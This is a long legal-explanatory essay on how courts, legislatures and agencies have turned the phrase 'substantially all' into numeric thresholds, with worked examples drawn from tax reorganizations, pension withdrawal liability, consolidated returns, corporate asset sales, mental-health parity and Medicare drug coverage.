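Before agreeing to a deal, a company can ask the IRS for an advance ruling, a letter that applies tax law to the deal as the company describes it. *Rev. Proc. 77-37* (1977) set out the conditions under which the IRS would ordinarily rule favorably. For the purpose of such a ruling, a transfer satisfies the "substantially all" requirement if it includes at least 90% of the market value of the company's net assets (everything it owns minus its debts) and at least 70% of the market value of its gross assets (everything it owns).

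The IRS stated that operating rules like this guideline "do not define, as a matter of law, the lower limits" of "substantially all". A company that falls short of the guideline can go ahead without a ruling and defend the deal in court if the IRS challenges it. For example, the Third Circuit accepted the gasoline distributor's 86%, although a company with no debts has to transfer 90% to meet the guideline.

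Suppose a company has gross assets of 100 and debts of 40, so its net assets are 60. To meet the guideline, it must transfer at least 70 of gross assets and 54 of net assets (90% of 60). Whether it succeeds depends on what it does with the assets it holds back:

| What the company holds back | Gross assets transferred | Debts the buyer takes on | Net assets transferred | Meets both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
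| 30 to pay debts | 70 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| 24 to pay debts, 6 for shareholders | 70 | 16 | 54 | Yes, exactly |
| 6 for shareholders | 94 | 40 | 54 | Yes |
| 30 for shareholders | 70 | 40 | 30 | No |
| 40 to pay debts | 60 | 0 | 60 | No |

The company can hold back up to 30 in total, but no more than 6 of that can go to its shareholders. Wellen traces this design to *Smith*, where a company transferred 71% of its gross assets and nearly all of its net assets. The Board's hypothetical company would pass the net test but fail the gross test, as the Board thought it should.

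Even this precise-looking rule is ambiguous. The table subtracts the debts that the buyer takes on before comparing the transfer with the company's net assets. Wellen noted that one could instead compare the gross assets transferred with the company's original net assets. On that reading, the company could pay its shareholders 30 rather than 6 and still pass, since it would be transferring 70 and needs only 54. He found the table's reading more natural at first glance and closer to the cases, but preferred the other because the table's reading stops a company from buying out even a small group of shareholders before the deal.

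Under the guideline, special payouts a company makes just before the transfer also count as part of the plan. If the company in the example paid its shareholders 30 the week before the deal, its original gross assets would still be 100. The Third Circuit had been less strict about timing. It reasoned that the gasoline distributor could have given its investments to its stockholders first and then transferred the rest, so the order shouldn't matter.

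Unlike the 1957 ruling, the guideline does not distinguish business assets from other assets. Wellen presumes the IRS wanted a rule that was easy to administer. By the time he wrote, the agency had generally stopped giving advance rulings on mergers of this kind, but the 90/70 test was still lawyers' main guidance. Fifteen years later, The Tax Adviser's *The “Substantially All” Requirement* (2008) still describes the IRS using 90/70 for rulings and courts applying a more flexible test that focuses on operating assets.

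### Does cash from a sale count?

The assets the buyer receives don't have to be ones the target had always owned. In *Rev. Rul. 88-48*, a company had two businesses of equal size, one selling hardware and the other plumbing supplies. The buyer wanted only the hardware business, so the company sold the plumbing business to outsiders for cash, then transferred the hardware business and all the cash to the buyer in exchange for stock.

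The IRS decided that the buyer had acquired substantially all the company's properties, even though half of the company's historic business, the plumbing business, had gone to unrelated people. It reasoned that cash had replaced the plumbing business, and the company had kept none of that cash but passed it to the buyer. If the shareholders had taken the cash instead, the buyer would have received only half of the value. Congress wanted to stop companies from dividing their assets into two sets under the same owners, and that hadn't happened here because the shareholders had no remaining interest in the plumbing business.

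After the deal, a separate rule requires the buyer to continue the target's historic business or use a "significant portion" of its historic business assets. An example in the Treasury's regulations treats one-third as significant, so a buyer that had to acquire substantially all of the target's assets may need to keep only a third of them. According to The Tax Adviser, the buyer can therefore resell much of what it acquired without disqualifying the reorganization.

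### When the government wanted a reorganization

In the cases so far, the taxpayer wanted a reorganization and the IRS denied that there was one. In another group of cases, they took the opposite positions.

For much of the twentieth century, individuals paid a far higher tax rate on dividends than on capital gains. The money an owner received when a company closed down usually counted toward a capital gain. An owner whose company had accumulated a lot of cash could therefore transfer its working business to a second company he also owned, close the first, and take the cash at the lower rate, while the business went on as before. To stop this, the IRS argued that the owner had only reorganized his company, in which case the cash was taxable as a dividend. But this type of reorganization required the second company to acquire "substantially all of the assets" of the first, and owners argued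 that it had not, because they had kept too many of the assets themselves.

In *James Armour, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1964), the Tax Court held that a company had acquired substantially all of another company's assets when it received 51% of them by value. James Armour and his wife owned both construction companies. One owned the equipment, and the other rented it and did the work. In 1959, the first company transferred its equipment, furniture and cars to the second and closed. The couple received about $1.1 million from the first company, and the IRS demanded almost $666,000 in additional tax. The transferred assets were worth $628,578 out of about $1.23 million. The share rises to about 66% if we include an office and a storage shed that the second company kept renting from the couple. The court found that the second company owned or could use everything essential to the business, and that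 it didn't need the remaining cash and receivables to run it.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Moffatt v. Commissioner* (1966). The owners of a California engineering consultancy had moved its staff and new work to a second company. The first company kept land and building plans worth 35.48% of its book assets, so it transferred at most 64.52%. Two of the three judges adopted the approach of the IRS's 1957 ruling. The land had never played any part in the business, and the majority reasoned that a consultancy's most valuable assets were its reputation and experienced employees, even though neither appears on a balance sheet.

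The third judge, Walter Craig, thought even 64.52% was generous. By his figures, only $68,572 of the $239,523 that the owners received in the liquidation, or about 29%, had indisputably reached the new company. Much of the rest was cash the owners had lent to the company. Craig objected that Congress had written "assets", not "operative assets". He also rejected the IRS's argument that Congress had meant 50%.

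The IRS soon accepted a similar share in its own rulings. In *Rev. Rul. 70-240* (1970), one person owned two companies, and the first sold its operating assets to the second for 34 units while keeping 33 units of cash, receivables and investments. The IRS treated the operating assets, about 51% of the total, as substantially all, so the owner's payout was taxable as a dividend. The 90/70 guideline, which the agency published seven years later, applies to the same section of the tax code. It is consistent with the 1970 ruling because it sets an amount that is certainly enough for a favorable ruling, not the least that could be enough.

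The lowest figure, about 15%, comes from *Smothers v. United States* (Fifth Circuit, 1981). J. E. and Doris Smothers owned two companies in Texas that rented out industrial uniforms. In 1969 one company sold the other assets for $22,638, about 15% of its net value, and closed. The couple received $149,162. Both sides agreed that the business needed none of the assets sold. The court still held that substantially all of the company's assets had been transferred, because its real assets were its reputation, its sales staff and J. E. Smothers's work as manager. The other company immediately hired all three employees, and most of the customers followed.

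| Case | Who argued for a reorganization | Share of assets transferred | Substantially all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arctic Ice Machine* (1931) | Taxpayer | 68% | No |
| *Smith* (1936) | Taxpayer | 71% of gross | Yes |
| *Western Industries* (1936) | Taxpayer | About 80% | Yes |
| *Pillar Rock* (1937) | Taxpayer | 57% or 68% | No |
| *First National Bank* (1939) | Taxpayer | 86% | Yes |
| *James Armour* (1964) | IRS | 51% | Yes |
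| *Moffatt* (1966) | IRS | At most 64.52% | Yes |
| *Smothers* (1981) | IRS | 15% of net value | Yes |

### Did the purpose of the rule change the threshold?

The Ninth Circuit had to explain why 68% was too little in 1937 and 64.52% was enough in 1966. In a footnote to *Moffatt*, the majority reasoned that the cannery had needed to prove a transfer of substantially all its assets to avoid tax, and that a different standard applied when the taxpayers were relying on the phrase to pay the lower capital gains rate. Courts often read exceptions to taxes narrowly, and on this view they should read the phrase strictly or loosely depending on which reading keeps the exception narrow. (The same footnote reports that 85.2% was not enough in *Western Industries*. The D.C. Circuit in fact ruled for the taxpayer.)

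That explanation doesn't fit every case. The Third Circuit disregarded the gasoline distributor's investments even though this helped the taxpayers. The government also had trouble in *National Bank of Commerce of Norfolk v. United States* (1958), a dispute over the 1927 combination of three Virginia banks. The combined bank said it had bought the business of one, a trust company, and wanted to count $500,000 of goodwill as capital when calculating its excess profits tax. The government argued that the deal was a reorganization.

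By book value, the combined bank had received 78% of the trust company's assets. The government got 92% by valuing the loans and investments left behind at the low prices they fetched around the time of the 1929 crash. Judge Hoffman objected that nobody could have foreseen those prices in 1927, and put the share at about 81%. He thought the IRS's 1957 ruling strengthened the bank's case, because the assets left behind were ordinary business assets for a bank and weren't kept to pay debts. He did not ignore them just because the government wanted the deal to count as a reorganization.

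The aims of the rules better explain why the percentages differ. When two unrelated companies combine, a large share of assets left behind may mean that the target has split itself in two, so there is good reason to count those assets. When an owner moves a business between two companies he controls, the assets left behind are often the cash he is trying to extract. The Fifth Circuit showed what would happen if a court counted that cash and read "substantially all" to mean more than 90%. A company could stop paying dividends, save cash until it exceeded 10% of its assets, transfer the business to a sister company, and close. Its owner would then pay a lower rate than the dividend rate because he had taken out a lot of cash rather than a little.

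The provision's history supports the same reading. Before 1954, this type of reorganization had no "substantially all" requirement, and courts almost always let the IRS use the provision against owners who extracted earnings. Wellen reads the Senate committee's 1954 report as showing that Congress added the requirement to exclude corporate divisions. That aim doesn't suggest that Congress also wanted to let owners avoid the provision by leaving more cash behind.

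But the aim of the rule doesn't explain *Pillar Rock*, in which the company stopped trading at once and its cannery went to a single buyer. The company had divided nothing, and under the later cases a court could have ignored its receivables. The best defense of the decision is that the receivables were a third of the company's assets and, as far as the opinion shows, the company didn't need them to pay debts.

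In the cases about extracting earnings, the courts changed which assets they counted more than the percentage they required. In *Smothers*, the Fifth Circuit counted "all the assets, and only the assets, necessary to operate the corporate business", including ones that accountants leave out. By that measure, the Smotherses' company had transferred nearly everything, and its apartment building and airplane were irrelevant. It is therefore wrong to cite *Smothers* as a case in which 15% was substantially all, because the 15% comes from a calculation the court didn't use. *Moffatt* and *James Armour* are similar, since in both cases the second company ended up with almost everything the business used.

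This approach has a drawback, because a court can't reliably value a sales team or a reputation. Craig tried, and calculated that even if the engineering firm's goodwill had been worth $180,000, the firm would have transferred less than 80% of its assets. The dissenting judge in *Smothers* made a more basic objection, that employees aren't property. In the judge's view, they were free to work anywhere after the company closed, and the ruling penalized an owner for finding them jobs. The majority in *Moffatt* had answered a similar argument by observing that employees seldom resign all at once. That is true, and it shows that the staff will probably come along, but it doesn't show that one company has transferred them to another.

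Wellen warned against applying these decisions to deals between unrelated companies. Such companies bargain over the price, which gives the court decent evidence of what the assets are worth, and they often want opposite tax results. But an owner on both sides of a deal can choose whichever form saves the most tax. Wellen wanted clearer rules for acquisitions but not for owners who extract earnings, because he thought uncertainty probably discouraged them from trying. By then Congress had removed most of the tax advantage by taxing companies on more of their gains when they liquidate and by reducing the benefit of the capital gains rate.

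### Other numbers in the tax code

Elsewhere in tax law, officials have attached fixed percentages to "substantially all", and in one case Congress dropped the phrase and wrote a number instead:

| Rule | What has to reach the threshold | Share | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity zones, use of property | Use of a business's property inside the zone | 70% | Treasury regulation |
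| Research tax credit | Research activities that are part of a process of experimentation | 80% | Treasury regulation |
| Private operating foundations | Income that a foundation spends directly on its own charitable work | 85% | Treasury regulation |
| Opportunity zones, holding period | Time for which the property meets the use test | 90% | Treasury regulation |
| Corporate spin-offs | A parent's gross assets that are stock or securities of active subsidiaries | 90% | IRS guideline for advance rulings |
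| Tax-exempt bonds for airports and similar facilities | Bond proceeds that pay for the facility | 95% | Statute |

The bond rule used to say "substantially all", which the Treasury interpreted as 90%. Congress replaced the phrase with 95% in 1986.

Opportunity zones are poor areas in which investors can get tax breaks, and the law on them uses "substantially all" several times. Tax Notes, a tax publication, reports why the Treasury set the threshold at 70% in some places and 90% in others. Investors can easily control how long they hold property, so the Treasury thought it fair to require 90% there. It also worried about how the tests combine. A business must meet one test for the share of its property that qualifies, another for how much of that property's use is in the zone, and a third for how much of the time. If each test required only 70%, a business could pass all three with about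 34% of its property's total use in the zone (70% of 70% of 70%). Raising the time test to 90% raises that minimum to about 44%, which is still less than half.

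## Must the phrase be turned into a number, and who should choose it?

The Treasury writes the tax regulations, so it can define "substantially all" as 70% for one purpose and 90% for another. Where no regulation sets a number, a judge has to decide whether to choose one. Delaware's judges have refused to, but in 1990 a federal appeals court read the phrase as 85% in a dispute over truck drivers' pensions, even though two members of Congress had given incompatible accounts of its meaning.

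### A pension fund for truck drivers

Many American truck drivers belong to multiemployer pension plans, which many companies pay into. If a plan has promised more in pensions than it can pay, a company that leaves shifts its share of the shortfall onto the companies that stay. A 1980 federal law therefore requires a departing company to pay that share.

Congress made an exception for trucking. Small trucking firms often open and close, and when one leaves a plan, another usually takes over its freight and its contributions. The exception applies only if employers "primarily engaged" in trucking, or in two related industries, make "substantially all of the contributions" that the plan requires.

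Continental Can employed drivers to carry its goods around Chicago and paid into the Chicago Truck Drivers Pension Fund for them. It closed its trucking operation in July 1985 and left the fund, which demanded that Continental pay its share of the shortfall. An arbitrator found that 61.6% of the fund's money came from trucking companies and that "substantially all" meant 85%, so he ordered Continental to pay more than $700,000. Continental argued that any majority was enough.

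The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, ruled for the fund. In *Continental Can Company, Inc. v. Chicago Truck Drivers*, Easterbrook (1990) began by asking whether a company would think it had received "substantially all" of a price if the customer had paid 50.1% of it. He thought the phrase sounded like "less than all, but not much less".

Continental's best evidence came from David Durenberger, the senator who sponsored the trucking exception. The Senate's committees sent the bill to the floor in July 1980 with the exception in it, but their report did not explain "substantially all". On August 25, Representative Thompson, the bill's House manager, told members that the IRS had read the same phrase in tax law as at least 85%, and that the House intended the same meaning. The House passed the bill unanimously that day. On August 26, Durenberger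 put a statement in the Congressional Record, the official account of debates, saying that the exception would apply if trucking employers made "the majority" of contributions. President Carter signed the bill on September 26. Almost two months later, Durenberger inserted another statement, in which he gave the figure as 50.1% and said he was "amazed" that Thompson had tried to interpret an amendment he had no part in writing.

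Easterbrook gave no weight to the November statement because neither the legislators who voted for the bill nor the president who signed it could have relied on it. In his view, legislative history is useful only as evidence of how a text developed and what its readers understood by it, so "subsequent legislative history" was an oxymoron. He also gave little weight to the August statement. Both chambers had already accepted the wording of the exception by then, and Durenberger seems to have inserted his remarks in the Record without delivering them, so other members could hardly have agreed to his reading.

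Continental treated the sponsor's intention as the law and the words as evidence of it. Easterbrook thought this was backwards, since Congress had voted on the words and the president had signed them. If Durenberger wanted a majority rule, he could have proposed the word "majority" and let his colleagues vote on it.

### Why would Congress choose an unclear phrase?

Easterbrook was puzzled that Congress had not written a percentage, since "two thirds" is as easy to write as "substantially all". He suggested that legislators may like the phrase because it lets them "say different things to different interest groups". Thompson could tell the pension funds that the exception was narrow while Durenberger told trucking companies that it was broad, and neither had to win a vote on a number. Easterbrook conceded that the record also fitted a simpler explanation, that Durenberger had meant to propose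 a majority rule and picked the wrong words.

Judge Flaum agreed that the fund should win but declined to join this part of the opinion. He called it an "unnecessary excursion" into the motives and workings of the legislature. He doubted that the court needed the legislative history, because the phrase plainly did not mean a bare majority. He also thought the history was at best neutral, because Durenberger's August statement and Thompson's deserved equal weight and supported opposite readings.

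Flaum's approach is more cautious, but it does not decide the case by itself. Trucking companies contributed 61.6%, which is more than a bare majority, and we cannot tell from the plain meaning of the phrase that 61.6% is too little. To reach that conclusion, Flaum had to rely on the tax regulations and two earlier trial-court decisions, as Easterbrook did.

### How firm is the 85%?

Easterbrook called "substantially all" a phrase with a special legal meaning, which the IRS "decodes" as 85%. He listed regulations on school buses, private foundations and foreign companies that use that number, and wrote that every regulation the court could find required 85% or more. That may have been true of the regulations in 1990, but it was an incomplete description of tax law because it left out the reorganizations in which the IRS and the Tax Court had accepted about 51%. Easterbrook also cited the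 90/70 guideline only for its 90%.

Thompson's statement is better evidence for 85%. He named the number on the House floor before the vote, and nobody there contradicted him. But his statement was not exact either. One of his two examples was the rule on industrial development bonds, for which the Treasury required 90%. That fits his phrase "at least 85 percent" but is a higher threshold.

The fund would also have won if the court had chosen two-thirds or 80%. *Continental Can* is therefore strong authority that 61.6% is not substantially all of a plan's contributions, and weaker authority that 84% would not be.

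Continental also argued that almost no plans would qualify for the exception if the threshold were 85%. The Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, had looked at nine trucking plans and found that only one, with fewer than 400 participants, met it. Easterbrook replied that "Congress enacted the percentage and not the expectation". He imagined a statute that explicitly said 85% and a committee report that predicted two-thirds of the industry would qualify. In his view, if only a tenth did, no court would lower the threshold to make the prediction come true.

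This comparison is flawed because the real statute did not say 85%. When a legislature leaves the number open, evidence that one candidate would make the provision nearly useless seems relevant to the choice. Easterbrook's better answer was that the threshold was not the main reason funds failed to qualify. The exception counts a contribution only if the employer is "primarily engaged" in trucking. Continental primarily made cans, so everything it paid for its drivers counted against the exception. Easterbrook wrote that if Congress had asked whether the *employees* were truckers, this fund and many others would have qualified, even at 85%.

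### Four ways to make the phrase firmer

Legislators and agencies have tried to spare courts this kind of dispute in several ways:

| Rule | What they added | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns of affiliated companies | 95% of the voting stock, in place of "substantially all the stock" | Congress |
| Stockholder votes under the Model Business Corporation Act | A guarantee that no vote is needed if the company keeps a business of a certain size | A bar association committee, then state legislatures |
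| Health insurance for mental illness | "Substantially all" means at least two-thirds | Three federal departments |
| Medicare drug coverage | "Substantially all" means all, apart from listed exceptions | The agency that runs Medicare |

### From "substantially all the stock" to 95%

During the First World War, Congress taxed companies' profits at steep rates that depended on how much capital they had invested. An owner with two companies could reduce the total tax by having one sell to the other at an artificial price, shifting profit to the company where it would be taxed least. The Treasury responded by requiring affiliated companies to file one consolidated return, as if they were a single business. Congress wrote this practice into law in the Revenue Act of 1918, which defined companies as affiliated if one owned or controlled "substantially all the stock" of the other, or if "the same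 interests" owned or controlled substantially all the stock of both.

The Treasury said in its regulations that the phrase did not mean any particular percentage. But it treated ownership of 95% of the voting stock as conclusive proof of affiliation, and required companies to disclose all the facts if the share was 50% or more. Companies therefore knew that 95% was enough, but not whether a smaller share would qualify.

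Courts soon denied that the Treasury could fix even that point. In *In re Temtor Corn & Fruit Products Co*, Faris (1924) reasoned that the tax commissioner could decide how affiliated companies should file, but that the statute defined which companies were affiliated. Judges therefore had to decide what "substantially all" meant, however useful an "arbitrary standard" might be to tax officials. One company held all of another's voting stock, while some 3,000 other people held preferred stock that normally carried no vote. Faris decided that Congress had meant only voting stock, which made the share 100%, so the outcome didn't depend on what percentage counted as "substantially all".

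Judges had said the question was theirs to decide, but they did not agree on an answer. By 1930 they had considered the provision in about nineteen cases, which Mack reviewed for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Cleveland, P. & E. R. Co* (1930). The Court of Claims itself had reached opposite results in two cases where one company held 80% of another's common stock. In one case the parent had a right to buy the other 20% before anyone else could, and the court found no affiliation. In the other, a salesman held the 20% as part of his pay and the parent had an option on it, and the court found the companies affiliated.

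The case before Mack concerned two electric railways. One ran from Cleveland to Painesville and the other continued to Ashtabula, and the same managers operated them as one line. The first company hired the workers, supplied the power and did the repairs for both. It billed the second company for an arbitrary share of the costs, and the second never paid in cash. The two looked like the kind of single business that Congress had wanted to tax as one. But the first company owned only 70.9% of the second's stock. With other stockholders' proxies, it cast more than 99% of the votes at the annual meetings.

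Mack ruled that the companies were not affiliated. The first company voted 77–84% of the stock, and he did not think that could be "substantially all". He accepted that Congress meant to tax economic units, but Congress had made ownership or control of stock the test, and a court could not ignore that test to give the purpose its full effect. Easterbrook reasoned in much the same way about trucking sixty years later.

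The U.S. Supreme Court was also strict in *Handy & Harman v. Burnet* (1931), holding that control resting on other stockholders' acquiescence or on business convenience does not count unless it is legally enforceable. Two years later, in *Atlantic City Electric*, Chief Justice Hughes applied that rule to a holding company that owned all of an electric utility's common shares but none of its preferred shares, which also carried votes. The holding company had about 77% of the total, which was not enough.

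Congress had already abandoned the phrase for later years. The House bill of 1924 replaced it with 85% of the voting stock, and the Senate raised this to 95%, which became law. The Senate Finance Committee said it wanted to replace "the indefinite language of the existing law". The House bill also exempted certain mutual insurers from tax if "substantially all the income" came from their members, and the committee changed those words to "85 per centum or more". In one bill, the same senators had replaced the phrase with 95% for one purpose and 85% for another. A legislature can openly choose a number without claiming to find it in the words, but a judge who chooses one has to explain where it came from.

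### What did the 95% settle?

*Good Mfg. Co. v. Burnet*, Groner (1932), shows how a number made the law more certain, because the court had to apply both the old law and the new. For 1920, it had to decide whether 88% of a company's stock was substantially all of it. Groner found that appeals courts had split, with some accepting 80% and others rejecting 85%. He found "no satisfactory yardstick" in their decisions and said his court could not supply one either, but it still ruled against affiliation. For 1924, he thought he could answer "in a few words", because the new statute required 95% ownership and employees held 10% of one company's stock.

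Those employees' stock also shows how rigid the number was. They had received it instead of salary, and the majority stockholders could buy back some of it at any time and the rest when the employees left. The salesman had held his 20% under a similar arrangement, and the Court of Claims had still found the companies affiliated. Under the new law, a company that gave its workers more than 5% of the voting stock could lose the right to file a consolidated return, even if this didn't change how anyone ran the business.

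The 1924 law replaced one vague phrase with a percentage but kept another, "the same interests", which courts still had to interpret to decide whether companies were affiliated. The IRS took it to mean the same people or firms, but the First Circuit disagreed in a case about two lumber businesses. Two men owned 99% of one company but only 91.5% of the other, and the president's sister and her husband held the rest. Without the family's shares the companies fell short of 95%, but the court treated them as affiliated anyway. The Board of Tax Appeals followed that decision in *Baker Lumber Co. v. Commissioner*, in which Blacic wrote that Congress would have said "the same individual" if it had meant that. Five of the Board's members dissented.

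Congress lowered the threshold to 80% in 1954. A company that wanted the benefits of a consolidated return, such as setting one subsidiary's losses against another's profits, now had an exact number to aim for. Amax, an American company, and a group of Japanese investors each owned half of Alumax, an aluminum manufacturer. In 1984 the owners gave each Amax share four votes and each Japanese share one. Amax could elect four directors, who had two votes each, and the Japanese investors could elect two, who had one vote each. This gave Amax 80% of the votes among both the stockholders and the directors.

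The investors had given up much less than this suggests. Alumax had to pay out 35% of its income as dividends, and 80% of those dividends went to the Japanese side. Both sides' directors had to approve a merger, a large purchase or the choice of a chief executive. Any Japanese director could also object to other decisions, and Amax then had to persuade arbitrators that the decision would not harm the Japanese investment.

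In *Alumax Inc. and Consolidated Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Cox (1999) refused to let Alumax join Amax's tax return, with about $129 million in tax for 1981–86 at stake. Alumax argued that it had met a bright-line test of 80% of the voting power. Cox answered that the statute left open the question "Power to do what?" Earlier rulings had equated voting power with the power to elect directors, but only because directors normally run a company. Here the directors could not run the company without the other side's consent.

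This decision is easier to reconcile with Easterbrook's than it seems, even though Cox relied on what Congress wanted and rejected a mechanical use of the percentage. He kept the 80% and used the law's purpose to decide what it measured, which the statute had not made clear. Still, Alumax had a fair complaint, because a company that relies on a number expects to be safe when it reaches that number, and the court's test also requires a judgment about how much real power the votes carry.

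By then Congress had tightened the rule for most companies. Since 1984 a parent has needed 80% of a subsidiary's stock by value as well as 80% of the votes. Alumax escaped the value requirement only because it had restructured shortly before the cutoff date, and Amax would almost certainly have failed it. But a parent's share of the value is more likely than its share of the votes to fall below 80% without a sale, because one class of stock can become more valuable than another. The statute, as govinfo publishes it, therefore authorizes the Treasury to disregard an "inadvertent" failure of the value test, and to accept a valuation that the group made in good faith. The value test made the rule harder to evade, but officials then needed discretion to excuse companies that failed it by accident.

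### The 25% safe harbor

The Model Business Corporation Act, written by an American Bar Association committee, once used "all, or substantially all" in its rule on asset sales, as Delaware does. In 1999 the drafters replaced the phrase with a test based on what the company keeps rather than what it sells. Stockholders now vote if a sale would leave the company "without a significant continuing business activity", in the words of Mississippi's version, which FindLaw reproduces.

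"Significant" is no clearer than "substantially all", so the drafters added a safe harbor. The company needs no vote if it keeps a business that made up at least 25% of its total assets at the end of the last fiscal year and at least 25% of either its pre-tax income or its revenue for that year. In Montana's version, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Shareholder Approval Of Certain Dispositions*, a company that meets this test has "conclusively" kept a significant business. Montana also counts subsidiaries as part of the company for this purpose.

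Unlike the 95% rule, the safe harbor does not decide the case when a company falls short. A company that keeps a business with 20% of its assets can still argue that the business is significant. Boards that stay well clear of the line get certainty, and a judge decides the other cases. Boards also know in advance which figures count, so they don't have to guess whether a court will prefer sale prices, book value or one year's revenue.

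Delaware's cases show how much difference this would make. In *Hollinger*, the company was keeping its Chicago Group, which would have passed the 25% tests for both assets and revenue, so its lawyers could have answered the stockholder's claim by pointing that out. In *Thorpe*, much of what the parent would have kept was cash, which is not a business activity, so the parent would probably have missed the safe harbor. A court would then have had to decide whether the remaining businesses were significant.

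*Katz* would probably be decided the other way. Plant Industries was keeping about half of its assets and revenue, so it would qualify if its remaining American operations counted as one business activity. By the court's figures, though, those operations were losing money, and the Canadian subsidiary Plant wanted to sell was profitable. Because the test accepts revenue instead of income, a company can sell its only profitable business, keep a large one that loses money, and still qualify. The fiscal-year rule stops a company from inflating a small business just before a sale, but it also lets the company count a business that was a quarter of its size at the end of the last fiscal year, even if that business has collapsed by the time the board signs.

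The safe harbor also permits larger sales than the Delaware cases do. A company can sell as much as three-quarters of itself without a stockholder vote if the remaining quarter is a real business. The drafters gained certainty partly by giving up some of the stockholders' protection, and each state has to decide whether to accept that tradeoff. The American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020) lists thirty-three jurisdictions that had adopted "all or substantially all" of the Act. The list doesn't show how many adopted the 25% rule, since a state could leave it out and still be included.

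### Two-thirds of medical benefits

Many American health plans used to charge patients more to see a psychiatrist than to see another doctor, or cover fewer visits. The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 requires that a plan's copayments, visit limits and similar restrictions on mental-health care be no stricter than the "predominant" ones that apply to "substantially all" medical and surgical benefits.

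The Departments of Labor, Treasury, and Health and Human Services issued rules under the Act in 2010 and final versions in 2013. The rules set "substantially all" at two-thirds, a figure regulators had already used under a narrower 1996 parity law. A plan must measure the two-thirds separately in each of six classes of benefits, such as in-network outpatient care and prescription drugs, as a share of the dollars it expects to pay for medical care in that class during the year.

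Suppose a plan expects to pay $10 million for in-network outpatient medical care, and $7 million of that is for services that require a copayment. That is 70%, so the plan may also charge a copayment for outpatient therapy. If only $6 million were for services that require a copayment, the plan could not charge one for therapy, even though copayments would still apply to most of its medical spending.

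A low threshold helps the insurer here, because the insurer must show that a restriction is nearly universal before extending it to mental-health care. At 85%, the plan in the example could not have charged the copayment. The departments chose a number well below what most people would call substantially all, and patients might reasonably think it too generous to insurers. But every plan can calculate in advance whether it meets the threshold, and a patient's lawyer can check the calculation.

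The rule soon produced odd results. Many plans charged a flat copayment for office visits and a percentage of the bill for other outpatient services, such as surgery or scans. If spending was divided fairly evenly between them, neither kind of charge reached two-thirds, and the plan could not charge patients anything for outpatient mental-health care, even though the law aimed only at equal treatment. The departments responded by keeping the threshold but letting plans treat office visits as a separate group. The copayment was then measured against spending on office visits alone and could easily pass the test.

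A percentage also works only for restrictions that someone can count. An insurer can discourage care by requiring approval before treatment or by paying therapists so little that few join its network, and a share of dollars doesn't measure how strict these practices are. The departments instead use a looser comparison with how the plan manages medical care. In 2023 they proposed applying the two-thirds test to these practices as well, but they dropped the idea from the 2024 final rule.

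### A list of exceptions instead of a number

Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people, pays for prescription drugs through private insurers. Each insurer keeps a list of the drugs it covers. In most classes, the list has to include only two drugs, so the insurer can bargain with manufacturers by threatening to leave a drug off. When the drug benefit began in 2006, the agency that runs Medicare feared that insurers would also use their lists to discourage people who were expensive to treat from enrolling, so it told insurers to cover "all or substantially all" drugs in six classes, including HIV drugs, cancer drugs and antidepressants.

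The agency's guidance defined "substantially all" as every drug in the class, with a few exceptions, rather than as a percentage. For example, an insurer could leave out a brand-name drug if it covered an identical generic, an extended-release pill if it covered the ordinary version, or a tablet if it covered the same drug as a capsule.

A percentage would have worked badly here. If a class had twenty drugs and the rule required 90%, each insurer could drop any two, and would have good reason to drop the ones that the costliest patients needed. Coverage of the other eighteen would not help a patient who depends on one of those two. The list allows an omission only where the patient can get nearly the same thing in another form. The standard is whether the missing part matters, much as in Delaware's qualitative test, but the agency decides this beforehand for each kind of omission.

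In 2010 Congress named the six classes in the statute and required insurers to cover all the drugs in them except those the agency exempts by regulation, so the requirement no longer depended on the word "substantially".

The main drawback of this certainty is higher prices, because a manufacturer that knows every insurer must cover its drug has less reason to offer a discount. The agency tried to loosen the rule in 2014 by removing some classes, including antidepressants, but withdrew the proposal after patients' groups and manufacturers objected. In 2018 it proposed letting insurers exclude a drug whose price had risen faster than inflation, but dropped that too. Insurers can still make some protected drugs harder to get, for example by requiring new patients to try a cheaper one first, so a patient may have to wait for a drug that is on the list.

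An agency can write such a list only if it knows what the whole includes. Medicare's officials could work from the drugs federal regulators had already approved, and they could say in advance which differences between two pills were unlikely to matter. When a new drug reaches the market, they know which class it belongs to and can apply the same exceptions.

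## Do "essentially all", "virtually all" and "almost all" demand more than "substantially all"?

Delaware's judges, the Treasury and the Medicare agency had to interpret the word "substantially", but some laws use "virtually all", "almost all" or "essentially all" instead. These phrases probably sound a little stricter to most English speakers. A company that kept a fifth of its assets might say it had sold substantially all of them, but it would be odd to say it had sold virtually all. Courts have rarely had to compare the phrases, so it is harder to tell whether the law treats them differently.

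### Rulings on "essentially all"

No leading American case appears to decide how large a share the exact words "essentially all" require in a statute, regulation or contract. Judges mostly use "essentially" to explain other words, as Strine did in *Hollinger* when he paraphrased Section 271's phrase as "essentially everything". In a dispute over the form of a candidate's nominating petition, judges explained "substantially" as meaning "essentially", "practically", "nearly", "almost" or "virtually", but they were deciding whether one document was close enough to another, not how much of something was enough. The list shows that judges treat these words as interchangeable when the differences between them don't affect the outcome.

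The best-known link between "essentially all" and "substantially all" is the American Bar Association's official comment to the 1984 version of the Model Business Corporation Act, which reportedly equated "substantially all" with "nearly all" or "essentially all". If so, the comment is decent evidence of how corporate lawyers understood the phrases in the 1980s. But it isn't law, and the drafters have since dropped the phrase. A judge could also use the comment either to read "substantially all" strictly or to read "essentially all" as loosely as courts have sometimes read "substantially all".

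Contracts might have produced more rulings, since the parties can use any phrase they like, but drafting specialists warn against such words. In *“Substantial” and “Substantially”*, a post on the contract-language blog AdamsDrafting, the writer wonders whether doing something "substantially" means doing more than 50% of it, 70% or 85.42%, and admits to having no idea.

With so little on "essentially all" itself, the best evidence comes from rules that use similar phrases.

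### "All or virtually all" made in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies an "all or virtually all" standard to unqualified "Made in USA" claims, meaning those without a qualifier such as "with imported parts". Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Made in USA Sweep Ahead of America's 250th Anniversary* (2026) traces the standard to 1997, and the agency put it into a binding rule on labels in 2021.

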